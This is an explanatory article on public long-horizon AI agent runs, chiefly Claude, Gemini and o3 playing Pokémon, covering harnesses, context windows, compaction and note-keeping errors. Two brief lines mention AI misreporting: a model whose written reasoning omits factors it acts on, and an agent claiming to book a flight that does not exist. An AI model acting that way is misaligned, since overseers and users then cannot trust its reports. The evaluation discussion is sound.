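# Public long-horizon demonstrations of AI agents: Pokémon livestreams and AI-run shops

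## How a language model is set to work for weeks

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in recent versions images too, and produces text. Most people know language models as chatbots, where an exchange lasts a few minutes and little depends on any single reply. In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave one of them the much longer task of playing Pokémon Red, a 1996 video game, and broadcast its attempts on the streaming site Twitch. Other developers soon streamed rival models playing Pokémon, and several projects put a model in charge of a small shop, with stock, prices and customers, for weeks at a time.

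These are long-horizon tasks, meaning they take hundreds or thousands of dependent steps, so early mistakes affect later steps. A model can't do such a task on its own because it only produces text. Somebody has to connect the text to a game console or a supplier's order form, show the model what happened, and prompt it again.

### One cycle of an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads the situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same loop can run a shop. Suppose a customer writes to ask for six cans of lemonade. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the history so far and the customer's message. The model reasons in text (four cans in stock, next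 delivery on Thursday) and then outputs a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that the software recognises, such as an order for 24 cans. The software, rather than the model, places the order. It then adds the supplier's confirmation or error message to the end of the history and sends the whole text back to the model for the next decision.

In Codex, the loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool, but on a game stream it keeps going.

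A step is one round of reasoning and action. Steps vary in size, so step counts from different projects are not directly comparable. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes a paragraph of reasoning about whether to flee from a wild bat, followed by a single button press. Liu's *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an independent analysis of the first stream, shows that one step could also contain a sequence of presses. A run is one continuous attempt from a fresh start.

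The harness, or scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and view of the world. One harness may give the model only a picture of the screen, while another may also read the player's exact position from the game's memory and pass it on as text, as the Claude stream's harness did. Because of such differences, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's engineers point out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

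A harness also contains guesses about the model's weaknesses, and the guesses go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness, so the resets were useless.

Many of the models in these demonstrations are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in text before they answer or act. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the first public Pokémon stream, was Anthropic's first reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*); OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others already had theirs. Anthropic explains in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that extended thinking gives the same model more time to work, up to a "thinking budget" that a developer can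 set. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning text, so each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same amount. Viewers of a stream can read the reasoning as it appears, but Anthropic's own research suggested that models very often act on factors that their written reasoning leaves out.

### What survives from one step to the next

A model's general knowledge comes from training, and in these set-ups it does not change during a run. The model can use the fact that it bought lemonade yesterday only if today's prompt includes text about the purchase. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

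The harness gets round this by resending the history at every step, which works until the history no longer fits in the model's context window. The window is the limited amount of text and images that the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's own output counts towards the limit. Claude's window in the first Pokémon stream was 200,000 tokens, according to Liu. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (a round number for illustration), the window is full after 200 steps. Anthropic reported play over tens of thousands of interactions, and at the same rate 20,000 steps would fill the window 100 times.

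Enlarging the context window has limited benefits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that also played Pokémon, accepts more than a million tokens. But *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans. Although Google's developers called this observation anecdotal, it fits a broader pattern. Anthropic writes in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that models recall information less accurately as the context gets longer, with a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure. One proposed reason is that the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relationships to track. Another is that training data contains fewer long texts than short ones.

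So the harness has to discard some of the history, usually through a process engineers call compaction. When the history nears the limit, the harness tells the model to summarise it, deletes the original and starts a new window with the summary at the top. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries over the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

A less drastic method deletes only old tool results and keeps a record that each call took place. Anthropic recommends this for results that the agent can fetch again, such as a stock list. The agent can't fetch a line of dialogue again if the character speaks only once.

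The third method is to have the agent write notes to a file outside the context window, which the harness or the agent brings back later. Anthropic illustrates this with the Pokémon agent, whose maps of explored areas, lists of achievements and tallies of training progress survived each clearing of the window. Notes can preserve a plan across thousands of steps, while repeated summarizing may lose it. But the model writes the notes, so they may be wrong.

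Anthropic's engineers write that compaction lets an agent continue with "minimal performance degradation", but they warn in the same article that a summary may drop details whose importance shows only later. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the standard methods as irreversible decisions, made when nobody can know which details future steps will need. One remedy is to store the full history outside the context window and let the model look things up. Vaughan (2026), in *Scroll*, reports that a group at Alibaba and Columbia University built such a system and claimed a gain of 37.4 percentage points on the hardest long-horizon benchmarks. That is a large gain, and it would be good to see other groups reproduce it.

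### How one wrong sentence can cost a hundred steps

Suppose an agent playing an adventure game has to leave a harbour town. At step 150 it walks to the north gate, where a guard says the gate stays shut until the evening bell. At step 200 the context window is nearly full, and the model writes a summary that includes the sentence "The north gate is closed, so the way out must be by sea." The harness then deletes the first 200 steps, including the guard's remark.

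From step 201 the agent tries the harbour. The ferryman offers nothing, so the model infers that it lacks a ticket and writes "find ferry ticket" in its notes. It questions the sailors and searches the warehouses. By step 300 its notes list all the places it has looked without finding a ticket. The bell rang at about step 210, but the agent was at the docks and had no reason to go back and check the gate.

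Each of those hundred steps was sensible, given the text in the window. The damage happened when the summary replaced the guard's exact words, which the model could have reread, with a conclusion that wasn't marked as a guess. This is called context poisoning, which means that the model keeps treating a false statement in its context or notes as true. The notes make the problem worse because they repeat the error, and the next summary will draw on both the notes and the current summary. Training a model to reason doesn't automatically prevent this, since careful reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

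Real cases look similar, although many of them end sooner. Liu found that Claude had written in its notes that the player was at the entrance to a Pokémon Center, the game's equivalent of a hospital, when the player was outside an ordinary house. A few steps later, Claude tried to go in, failed, and worked out the mistake. The error did little harm because it was exposed so quickly. Errors are more harmful when they lead an agent away from the evidence against them. Researchers have since tried to measure in laboratory experiments how mistakes accumulate over long runs.

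### Benchmarks and open-ended runs

Developers mostly compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, run under stated conditions. In a benchmark of a hundred exam questions, for example, the model starts each question with an empty history, so a wrong answer to question 7 doesn't affect question 8. Because the tasks are separate, testers can easily repeat them, which they need to do to measure reliability. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

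Some benchmarks, such as OSWorld, test agents over many steps. OSWorld measures whether a model can operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and each task starts afresh and has a defined end. In an open-ended run, by contrast, the effects of earlier steps carry over. An agent that overspends in its first week has less money in its second, and no tester restores the balance.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a test, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A shop's bank balance and a player's position in a game are outcomes, so judging a run by them makes it harder for an agent to appear successful just by writing well.

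A single month-long run can't show whether an agent's result came from skill or luck. If the agent takes the wrong tunnel in a cave and loses three days, the cause may be a persistent weakness of the model or an accident that a second run would avoid. Few projects have the time or money to repeat a run under identical conditions even once, let alone ten times.

David Hershey, who helped Anthropic's customers build agents and also built the Pokémon project, told Engadget that he was looking for a way to see how Claude handles work over a very long period. He could have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that would only have tested whether it follows instructions, which he already knew it did. In the week of the launch, his colleague Dianne Na Penn, who led research for the company's product team, told The Information that benchmarks "don't really tell the full story"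 of a model's quality, and compared them to judging a person's intelligence by a college admissions test.

Both of them had a new model to promote, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but there was measured evidence for it. On OSWorld, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor scored about the same when they could take only a few steps, and that the gap widened as the number of steps grew, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. Hershey told The Information that he doubted the new model would finish Pokémon, and later told Engadget that he didn't know how useful the game would remain as an internal benchmark.

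### Forerunners

The Pokémon stream took its format partly from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which more than a million people typed button presses into a chat window and jointly finished Pokémon Red in 16 days. Its nearer technical ancestor is Voyager, an agent for the building game Minecraft. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 propose its own tasks, write programs to carry them out and save the working ones for reuse, while a second copy of GPT-4 checked the results. Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* compares the stream to Voyager and adds that Voyager was more about the framework around the model than the quality of the model.

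### Chronology

- February 2014: an anonymous Australian programmer starts Twitch Plays Pokémon.
- May 2023: Wang and colleagues publish Voyager.
- Around June 2024: Hershey begins testing Claude models on Pokémon Red as a side project.
- February 2025: Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, publishes Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business.
- Late February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and opens the public Pokémon stream.
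- March 2025: Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.
- Spring 2025: an independent developer starts a stream of Google's Gemini playing Pokémon.
- April 2025: the AI Village opens, with several agents working on shared tasks in public.
- May 2025: Hershey restarts the Claude stream with a model from the Claude 4 series.
- December 2025: Anthropic publishes its account of the office shop's second phase.
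- 2026: Andon Labs opens a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each under the management of an AI agent.
- June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and presents a Pokémon run that relies on the screen image alone, which qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, later tries to reproduce.

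## Claude's livestreamed attempts at Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

In Pokémon Red, the player moves a character through towns, roads and caves, catching creatures and training them in turn-based battles. Eight towns have a gym, and beating a gym's leader earns a badge. A player with all eight badges can enter Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, and must then beat the Elite Four and the champion to finish the game. Claude generally handled the battles well, since they suit step-by-step reasoning in text. It lost most of its time outside battle, in caves and buildings where it had to find something.

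David Hershey tested successive Claude models on this game for nearly two years, the last fifteen months in public. The tests therefore show how one model family changed on the same long task, although the harness changed too. The table covers the models from the first stream onwards.

| Model | Furthest point | Steps or hours | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third badge | About 35,000 actions in Anthropic's own test; no further after more than 200,000 on a public run | Mt. Moon, false notes |
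| Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | Third badge | Opus 4: about 54,000 actions (380 hours) without a fourth badge | Team Rocket Hideout, Erika's gym |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | More than 230,000 steps | Silph Co., Cinnabar Mansion, boulder switches |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there, then months inside | Boulder switches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished Pokémon Red | About 325 hours | Boulder puzzles |
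| Claude Fable 5 | Finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake | Just over 50 hours | Not published |

### Hershey's harness

Hershey described his harness in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview from the stream's first days. He had tried Voyager and a few other published designs, but he learns best by building things himself, so he wrote his own. Over time he removed many of its parts, leaving a short prompt about playing Pokémon and three tools.

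One tool presses the console's buttons. Another lets Claude add, rewrite or delete any section of its notes, called the "knowledge base" in the harness. The notes are part of the prompt, so Claude sees them at every step. The last tool, the navigator, finds a path to a spot Claude chooses on the current screen and moves the player there, or returns an error if no path exists. Hershey added it because Claude was bad at judging how far the player was from the destination, and he called it the only simplification he really made.

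After every action, the harness sends Claude a screenshot and data from the game's memory, including the player's coordinates, money, badges and items, and the health of each Pokémon. An overlay on the screenshot marks the squares the player can walk on. Hershey told Engadget that he gave Claude access to the game's memory so it would get less confused when it misread the screen.

The harness summarizes the history every 30 actions. Claude had taken 16,884 actions in about three days when Hershey gave the interview, which works out to about one summary every eight minutes. A second Claude then reviews the notes for contradictions and outdated entries and passes its comments to the Claude that is playing.

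Hershey told MLOps Community that Anthropic had not trained Claude on the game. Before the stream, he had watched Claude 3 Sonnet fail to leave the first room. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got out of the house and wandered around. An updated version got its first Pokémon that October, and Hershey considered streaming it, but he thought the stream would have been over in about 12 hours.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon

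When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it published a chart showing that the model won its third badge after roughly 35,000 actions, or perhaps 140 hours of play. Claude did less well in the public runs, where it spent 78 hours on one run and 69 hours on the next in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels on the way to the second badge.

Although the cave isn't complicated, Claude walked in circles, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. It kept choosing a dead end over the correct route because the dead end was closer. Its notes helped less than they should have. Claude wrote that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern wall, then tried the wall again the next time it saw it. It also favoured places that its notes mentioned often. Once it reached a ladder it had rarely visited, then immediately went back to check one it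 had seen hundreds of times. A search should do the opposite, since places that appear often in the notes have usually been examined already.

The run that had spent 78 hours in the cave ended in the next town, Cerulean City. The player has to visit a character named Bill to advance, and Claude never talked to him. Viewers saw its notes fill with false statements about its progress and how to continue, until they contained almost nothing else, while Claude kept searching the city's southern wall. The stream's administrator remarked that some runs are just cursed and opened a vote on restarting. The run had lasted about 35,000 actions, the same number that had been enough to earn three badges in Anthropic's own test.

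On the next run, Claude developed what viewers called the blackout strategy. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player blacks out and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they used. Claude began losing battles on purpose to wake up outside Mt. Moon. Engadget presented this way of escaping the cave as one of Claude's more novel solutions.

People who followed the stream closely had a less flattering explanation. The game gives the name Route 4 to the road on both sides of Mt. Moon. Because Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, Claude concluded that it could get there from the near side without crossing the cave. So whenever it wandered into the cave and came close to the real exit, it lost on purpose and went back to look for a road that doesn't exist. After one blackout, it also deleted all its notes on the cave because it believed it had already made it through.

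Both accounts seem right. Losing on purpose is a resourceful way to get back to the entrance, and Hershey had hoped to see the new model try different strategies. But the plan depended on a false belief about the map, which Claude acted on without checking. Claude had missed for days that it was in a loop, and it got out only after the critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed its notes, pointed this out.

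Hershey said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would act on a guess for some hours, whereas earlier models would have done so forever. This was a real improvement, but "hours" was an underestimate. A later public run ended with only three badges after more than 200,000 actions.

### Four models with no new badge

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4* announced that Claude Opus 4 "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities". The company's example was a "Navigation Guide" the model wrote for itself while playing Pokémon. On the stream, Opus 4 had not won a fourth badge after about 380 hours and 54,000 actions. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story, although they reached the same point faster.

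The stream was not a fair test of the skill that Anthropic had advertised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create unlimited note files, which usually hurt its performance, but the new harness version gave Opus 4 a single file that it hadn't created. The new models were also little better than the old one at interpreting images. On MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, Anthropic's best score rose only from 75% to 76.5%.

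Opus 4 kept better track of its own failures. The stream's operator told a viewer that the model was aware when it had spent 100 steps on a problem, that it seemed to find this frustrating, and that he had to do more to persuade it that nothing was wrong. The old complaint about Claude was that it never got bored and so never gave up on a bad idea. Recognizing that it was stuck was not enough for Opus 4 to find a solution.

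These models got stuck for months at the Team Rocket Hideout and the gym of Erika, the fourth leader. The hideout is a maze with arrows on the floor that send the player spinning in a fixed direction. The gym stands behind a small tree that the player has to remove with the move Cut.

### Opus 4.5 takes better notes

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was clearly better than earlier models. It recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers on sight. Earlier models had written plenty of notes but seemed to read them almost at random. Opus 4.5 used its notes, and could usually find its way back to a place once it had written down the route. It also noticed sooner when events were repeating. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, whereas 3.7 Sonnet had needed about three days. Some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had solved the main problems and the rest would be easy.

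When Claude reached Erika's gym, it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the outside of the building. It knew it needed the move Cut to get in, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree it needed to cut was on the screen as it went by, but Claude was looking for an open path and gave no sign of noticing the tree.

Eventually Claude gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, where it got stuck again for 9,000 steps. The only way forward ran through two arrows to its left, but Claude knew that its goal, an elevator, lay to the right. It reached that spot dozens of times but noticed the arrows fewer than five times. At one point it mistook a stretch of grey wall for the elevator. When it returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost at once.

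The fullest account of what came next is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), written by a friend of Julian Bradshaw and edited by Bradshaw, both of whom had followed the streams for a year. Silph Co. is an office tower whose locked doors need a Card Key, which lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way corner. Opus 4.5 had become convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, walking past the key and sometimes dismissing it as an unimportant character. Then, on one visit, it picked up the key for no reason viewers could find. The building took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole run before it.

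Viewers had feared the next stage, the Safari Zone, the most, but it took Claude only 8,000 steps. Claude searched the area methodically and wrote down what it found. It collected Surf, a move for crossing water, but left behind the gold teeth that it would need to trade for Strength, a move for pushing boulders. When it realised much later that it needed Strength, it used its notes to go straight back.

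Claude then spent 112,000 steps in Cinnabar Mansion. The mansion has switches that open some barriers and close others, and Claude couldn't work out what each switch did. It drew wrong conclusions, wrote them down and relied on them. At the pace of this run's first 300 hours, 112,000 steps is at least four weeks of continuous play.

Claude's careful note-taking worked much better in the Safari Zone than in the mansion, probably because the Safari Zone stays the same, so a correct note about it remains correct. In the mansion, every switch changes the map. Claude could correctly note that a passage was open, press a switch on another floor, and come back to a wall. A useful note there has to record the positions of both the switches and the barriers, and Claude would have to understand the puzzle fairly well to know that in advance.

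### Victory Road

Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road and was stuck there at 230,000 steps. The player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and Claude didn't recognise the switches. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed around 200,000. Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 of those steps in two buildings, Silph Co. and the mansion, and would have arrived after roughly 40,000 without them. So Opus 4.6 was only a little faster through the easy parts, but much less prone to getting stuck for weeks.

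Better notes may explain some of this. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models' notes after 14,000 steps each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, mostly records of what characters had said, including two near-identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures, including the bag's 20-item limit, advice to try every entrance to an arrow maze, and the coordinates of a wall it had confirmed was solid. Anthropic chose these examples to make its models look good, but the public run is consistent with them.

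Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road. It found the switch in the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for this method, and Claude began to doubt that they had a switch.

Bradshaw and his friend concluded that Claude couldn't see the switch. A viewer who commented on their post disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch. More often, according to the viewer, it took the tile for decoration or for an item, which it didn't pursue. It once wrote down what a switch looks like, and the note helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. A player who needs to push a boulder onto something and sees one odd tile in the room should try that tile first. On the viewer's account, then, reasoning and memory contributed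 to the failure at least as much as vision did.

Opus 4.7 saw the switches easily and finished the game in May 2026, after about 325 hours. This favours the eyesight explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because a model that sees a tile clearly also has more reason to take it seriously. Claude still struggled with the puzzles. In one, it had a note and a stored picture showing that the switch was on the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It lost to the final opponents a couple of times, then remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

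Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. Earlier models tended to use Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, whenever they got confused, and leaving Victory Road resets its puzzles. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of its six Pokémon could learn the move, so it threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer described Dig as poison for every Claude so far. Another thought Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, because its notes were good enough for it to solve the same boulder puzzles repeatedly.

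The model was also quicker to give up on what it was doing, which helped it try new ideas sooner within a puzzle but led to wasted journeys over the whole game. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up caves, although the harness was already marking the walkable squares. In Silph Co. it found the Card Key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, left to do something else, and solved the problem only on a later visit. Bradshaw and his friend thought that several modest improvements had finally added up to a win, and that Opus 4.7 was not a big leap over the two models before it.

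### Why Claude got stuck

Claude showed the same four weaknesses across these episodes: poor vision, poor memory, false beliefs and a reluctance to explore. Each one makes the others worse, so they are hard to separate, but comparing episodes helps to tell them apart.

Poor vision was a serious handicap. When the first stream began, the leading models had trouble locating the three starting Pokémon on a table. Claude also gets no picture between button presses, so, as Engadget pointed out, it can't see the player walk into a tree and has to infer from the next screenshot that the move failed.

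Some of the worst delays happened even when the information was available. In Silph Co., the harness labeled items and characters with small text, so Claude didn't need to make out the key from a few pixels. At Erika's gym, the same model looked at a tree twice and noticed it only after it had stopped expecting an open path. Bradshaw's friend noticed that Opus 4.5 was most likely to overlook or invent objects when it believed it was close to its goal, and was fairly reliable the rest of the time. Better vision alone wouldn't fix that, although Opus 4.7, which had better vision, did it less.

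Even Opus 4.5 had a short memory. It could seem to remember about the last 15 minutes, but beyond that it had to rely on its notes, and one mistaken line could set it back for days. By Victory Road, Claude had picked up dozens of items, but unlike a child who had played that far, it didn't know what they looked like on the floor unless it had made a note.

False beliefs did the most damage when they determined where Claude looked, as with Route 4 and the items on the floor. They also made it more reluctant to explore. One viewer complained that Claude would spend days looking for an entrance 30 squares to the right without ever walking more than 20 squares that way. Another noticed that it would stand still, think at length, move one square up, think again and move back down. Most people would have got bored by then and run to every edge of the map. Claude reasoned carefully about each step,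 but it started from what it already believed and rarely took a step just to test those beliefs.

The change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is probably the best evidence of how much each weakness slowed Claude down. Opus 4.6 still had trouble with the Victory Road switches, so its vision can't have improved very much. Yet it avoided most of the 162,000 steps that Opus 4.5 had spent in two buildings, which suggests that better notes and fewer stubborn beliefs saved far more time than better vision did. Vision then became the limit in Victory Road, where a player who can't identify the switch has almost no other clues. This comparison rests on one run of each model, however, and Opus 4.6 may simply have been luckier in picking up items.

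### What the step counts hide

Hershey changed the harness many times, both adding help and removing it. Before or during the Opus 4.5 run, he added support for Surf because Claude could now get far enough to use it. He also made the Team Rocket Hideout easier by having the harness mark the arrow tiles as obstructions and wait for the player to stop spinning before taking the next screenshot. By the time of Opus 4.7, he had removed the critic, the hints about how to read the graphics, and much of the general advice in the prompt.

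For Opus 4.7 he added two tools, one that lets Claude zoom in on part of the screen and one that lets it store pictures for later. The zoom tool seems to have been meant for the Victory Road switches. Opus 4.7 didn't need it there, but did need it to read the direction of the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout. The stored pictures sometimes helped. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it took the blue-roofed building for a shop, and later used a saved screenshot to tell the buildings apart. Bradshaw and his friend doubted that the picture tool decided the result.

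A less visible change probably had a larger effect on the numbers. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in a single step, and could press A several times in a row to get through menus and conversations. Running away from a wild Pokémon therefore took fewer steps and used less of the context window, which is useful in a cave where wild Pokémon attack constantly. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 would do worse than Opus 4.6 if measured by button presses instead of steps, but added that earlier models might have just made more mistakes with longer sequences.

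Step size can vary between models even on the same harness. When qingze ran several models on a harness that suggested one to five button presses at a time, Fable 5 pressed more than one button in 85% of its calls and averaged 3.3 presses per call. Claude Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, never pressed more than three in a call. Models also reach the milestones in different orders. Opus 4.7 kept leaving one dungeon for another, so a chart of steps per milestone will make its run look more orderly than it was.

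The obvious remedy is to run the older models on the newest harness. Several commenters on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* asked for this and were told that a full game takes too long and costs too much. Until somebody pays for it, the furthest point reached is a safer measure than the number of steps. For example, Opus 4.7 finished the game, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Large gaps in step counts, such as 1,000 steps against three days in Mt. Moon, would probably remain after any reasonable correction, but a difference of a third is too small to read much into.

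### Claude Fable 5 and FireRed

All these runs gave Claude coordinates and a map of walkable squares. In June 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness". The company said that the model received only screenshots of the game, with no maps or navigation aids, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. A follower of the earlier streams put the run at just over 50 hours.

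If the claim holds, Fable 5 finished in less than a sixth of Opus 4.7's time and with much less help, a much bigger improvement than any between earlier models. But Fable 5's 50 hours and Opus 4.7's 325 are not directly comparable, because the models played different games. Fable 5 played FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red with clearer graphics, whose designers corrected some of the original's confusing details. For example, the player leaves the first room of Red by standing on a mat and pressing down, which baffled many children as well as Claude 3 Sonnet. The mat stands out more in the remake.

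The larger problem is that Anthropic published so little of the Fable 5 run. Anyone could watch Opus 4.7 circle a puzzle for a day, but for Fable 5 Anthropic released only two short, edited videos and soon took one down. The other is a time-lapse of less than a minute. Anthropic doesn't give the run's length in hours, step count or cost, or explain what "minimal" covers, such as how the model kept its notes. It also doesn't say how many attempts the model made, so the successful run may have followed several failures.

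Outside evidence partly supports the claim. qingze built a harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot and its own notes at each step, and let the game keep running while the model thought. The model played a Chinese translation of FireRed and had to summarise its history every 20 steps. It won the first badge after 1,785 steps, which cost $65.40. It still bumped into walls it should have remembered and took detours a child wouldn't take, but it recovered each time. Early on it discovered that the player can jump down ledges but can't climb them, wrote this down, and never wasted time on a ledge again.

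The first badge took about six hours. At that rate, eight badges would take 48 hours, so a total of just over 50 is plausible, although the later parts of the game are longer and include the places where earlier models got stuck. In the logs, Fable 5 also wrote down parts of the plot before they happened, so it wasn't working from sight alone in the sense most readers would assume. qingze stopped after 2,000 steps and estimated that a complete game would cost in the low thousands of dollars. For that amount, another group could check the rest of Anthropic's claim and publish the whole recording.

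## What changes when the harness or the model changes

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got further in Pokémon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, but its harness told it far more about the game, so its lead could have come from the model, the harness or both. In April, while Claude was stuck on three badges in Pokémon Red, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the almost identical Pokémon Blue on a rival stream, with about a third as many actions. It finished the game in May, and Google employees promoted the result as a win for Gemini.

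### Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini stream (PC Gamer, *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*). He described the harness on the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

At each step, the harness draws a grid on a screenshot and sends it to Gemini with data from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of each Pokémon. Claude's harness did much the same. Zhang's main addition was a map that fills in as Gemini explores. The harness sends the map to Gemini as text, with doors, ladders and other exits labeled. Claude could see which squares were walkable on the current screen, but had to rely on its notes to keep track of everything off-screen.

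The map also prompted Gemini to explore, because the gaps showed where Gemini hadn't been. After the first win, Zhang left the game running, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer suggested that Gemini had already mapped the whole cave, so no gaps were left to lead it towards the exit. If that's right, some of what looked like good exploration by the model came from the map.

Two helpers, both extra copies of Gemini with narrow instructions, handled the hardest navigation. The pathfinder planned routes by working through a search algorithm in text, for example by checking every square one move away, then every square two moves away, until it reached the goal. The boulder helper worked out how to push the boulders in Victory Road. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) remarks that Gemini needed only these two helpers to complete the game, one of them for a single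 kind of puzzle. According to Zhang, Gemini sometimes solved the boulder puzzles without help, but the helper made it more reliable.

It's unclear whether Claude or Gemini got more help with walking. Claude's navigator is an ordinary program, so it doesn't make reasoning mistakes, but it only reaches squares on the screen. Gemini's pathfinder can make mistakes, but it can plan a route across any area Gemini has already explored. One viewer argued that this was by far the bigger advantage, since Gemini could recross a familiar maze in a turn or two, while Claude might spend all day there and forget its goal. Claude spent days in Mt. Moon, which gives this argument some support.

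Every 25 turns, Zhang also had another copy of Gemini review the last 100 actions and suggest what to do next. The advice drew on what Gemini had learned in training, and Zhang warned that it was often wrong.

Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run. When Gemini couldn't get through a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout, he told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. On 14 April he gave it the pathfinder, and it got through. He also rewrote the prompt many times, until it included advice as detailed as using Surf when a long route crosses water.

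*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes Zhang's defence of these changes. He said they improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave no hints for particular places. The closest he came was telling Gemini to talk to one character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the original game. His defence is mostly fair, although general help can be hard to distinguish from a hint. For example, a pathfinder is a general tool, but Zhang added it because the model was stuck in a particular maze.

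### The first complete games

| Model | Game | Actions | Hours | Average time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | about 106,500 | about 815 | 28 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 36,801 | 406 | 40 seconds |
| o3 | Red | about 18,000 | 388 | 78 seconds |

For Gemini's second run, Zhang used a newer version of the model and left the improved harness unchanged throughout. He promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini hopelessly stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start again. The second win showed that the harness could work without a developer's intervention. Gemini also took two thirds fewer actions, but the reason is unclear because both the model and the harness had changed since the first run.

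Gemini still made some silly mistakes. It needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the champion. After losing, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to the Elite Four. It also treated an item called Full Heal as if it restored health, when it only cures conditions such as poison. Gemini can correctly explain what the item does when asked, but it didn't apply this consistently during play.

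OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, finished Red on a separate stream with its own harness. According to *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), in 2025 that harness supplied the player's location, party and money and the colours of the tiles, while the agent kept a goal list, a notepad and a map that it built itself. GPT-5 later finished Red in 6,470 steps, and later models, including GPT-5.1, completed other games in the series.

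These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models. o3 took about half as many actions as Gemini did in its second run, but nearly as many hours, and Karten, Grigsby and colleagues found that the streams had no shared definition of an action. Hours are also a poor measure, since they depend on the speed and availability of the company's servers. The game also pauses on all these streams while the model thinks, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage in the game.

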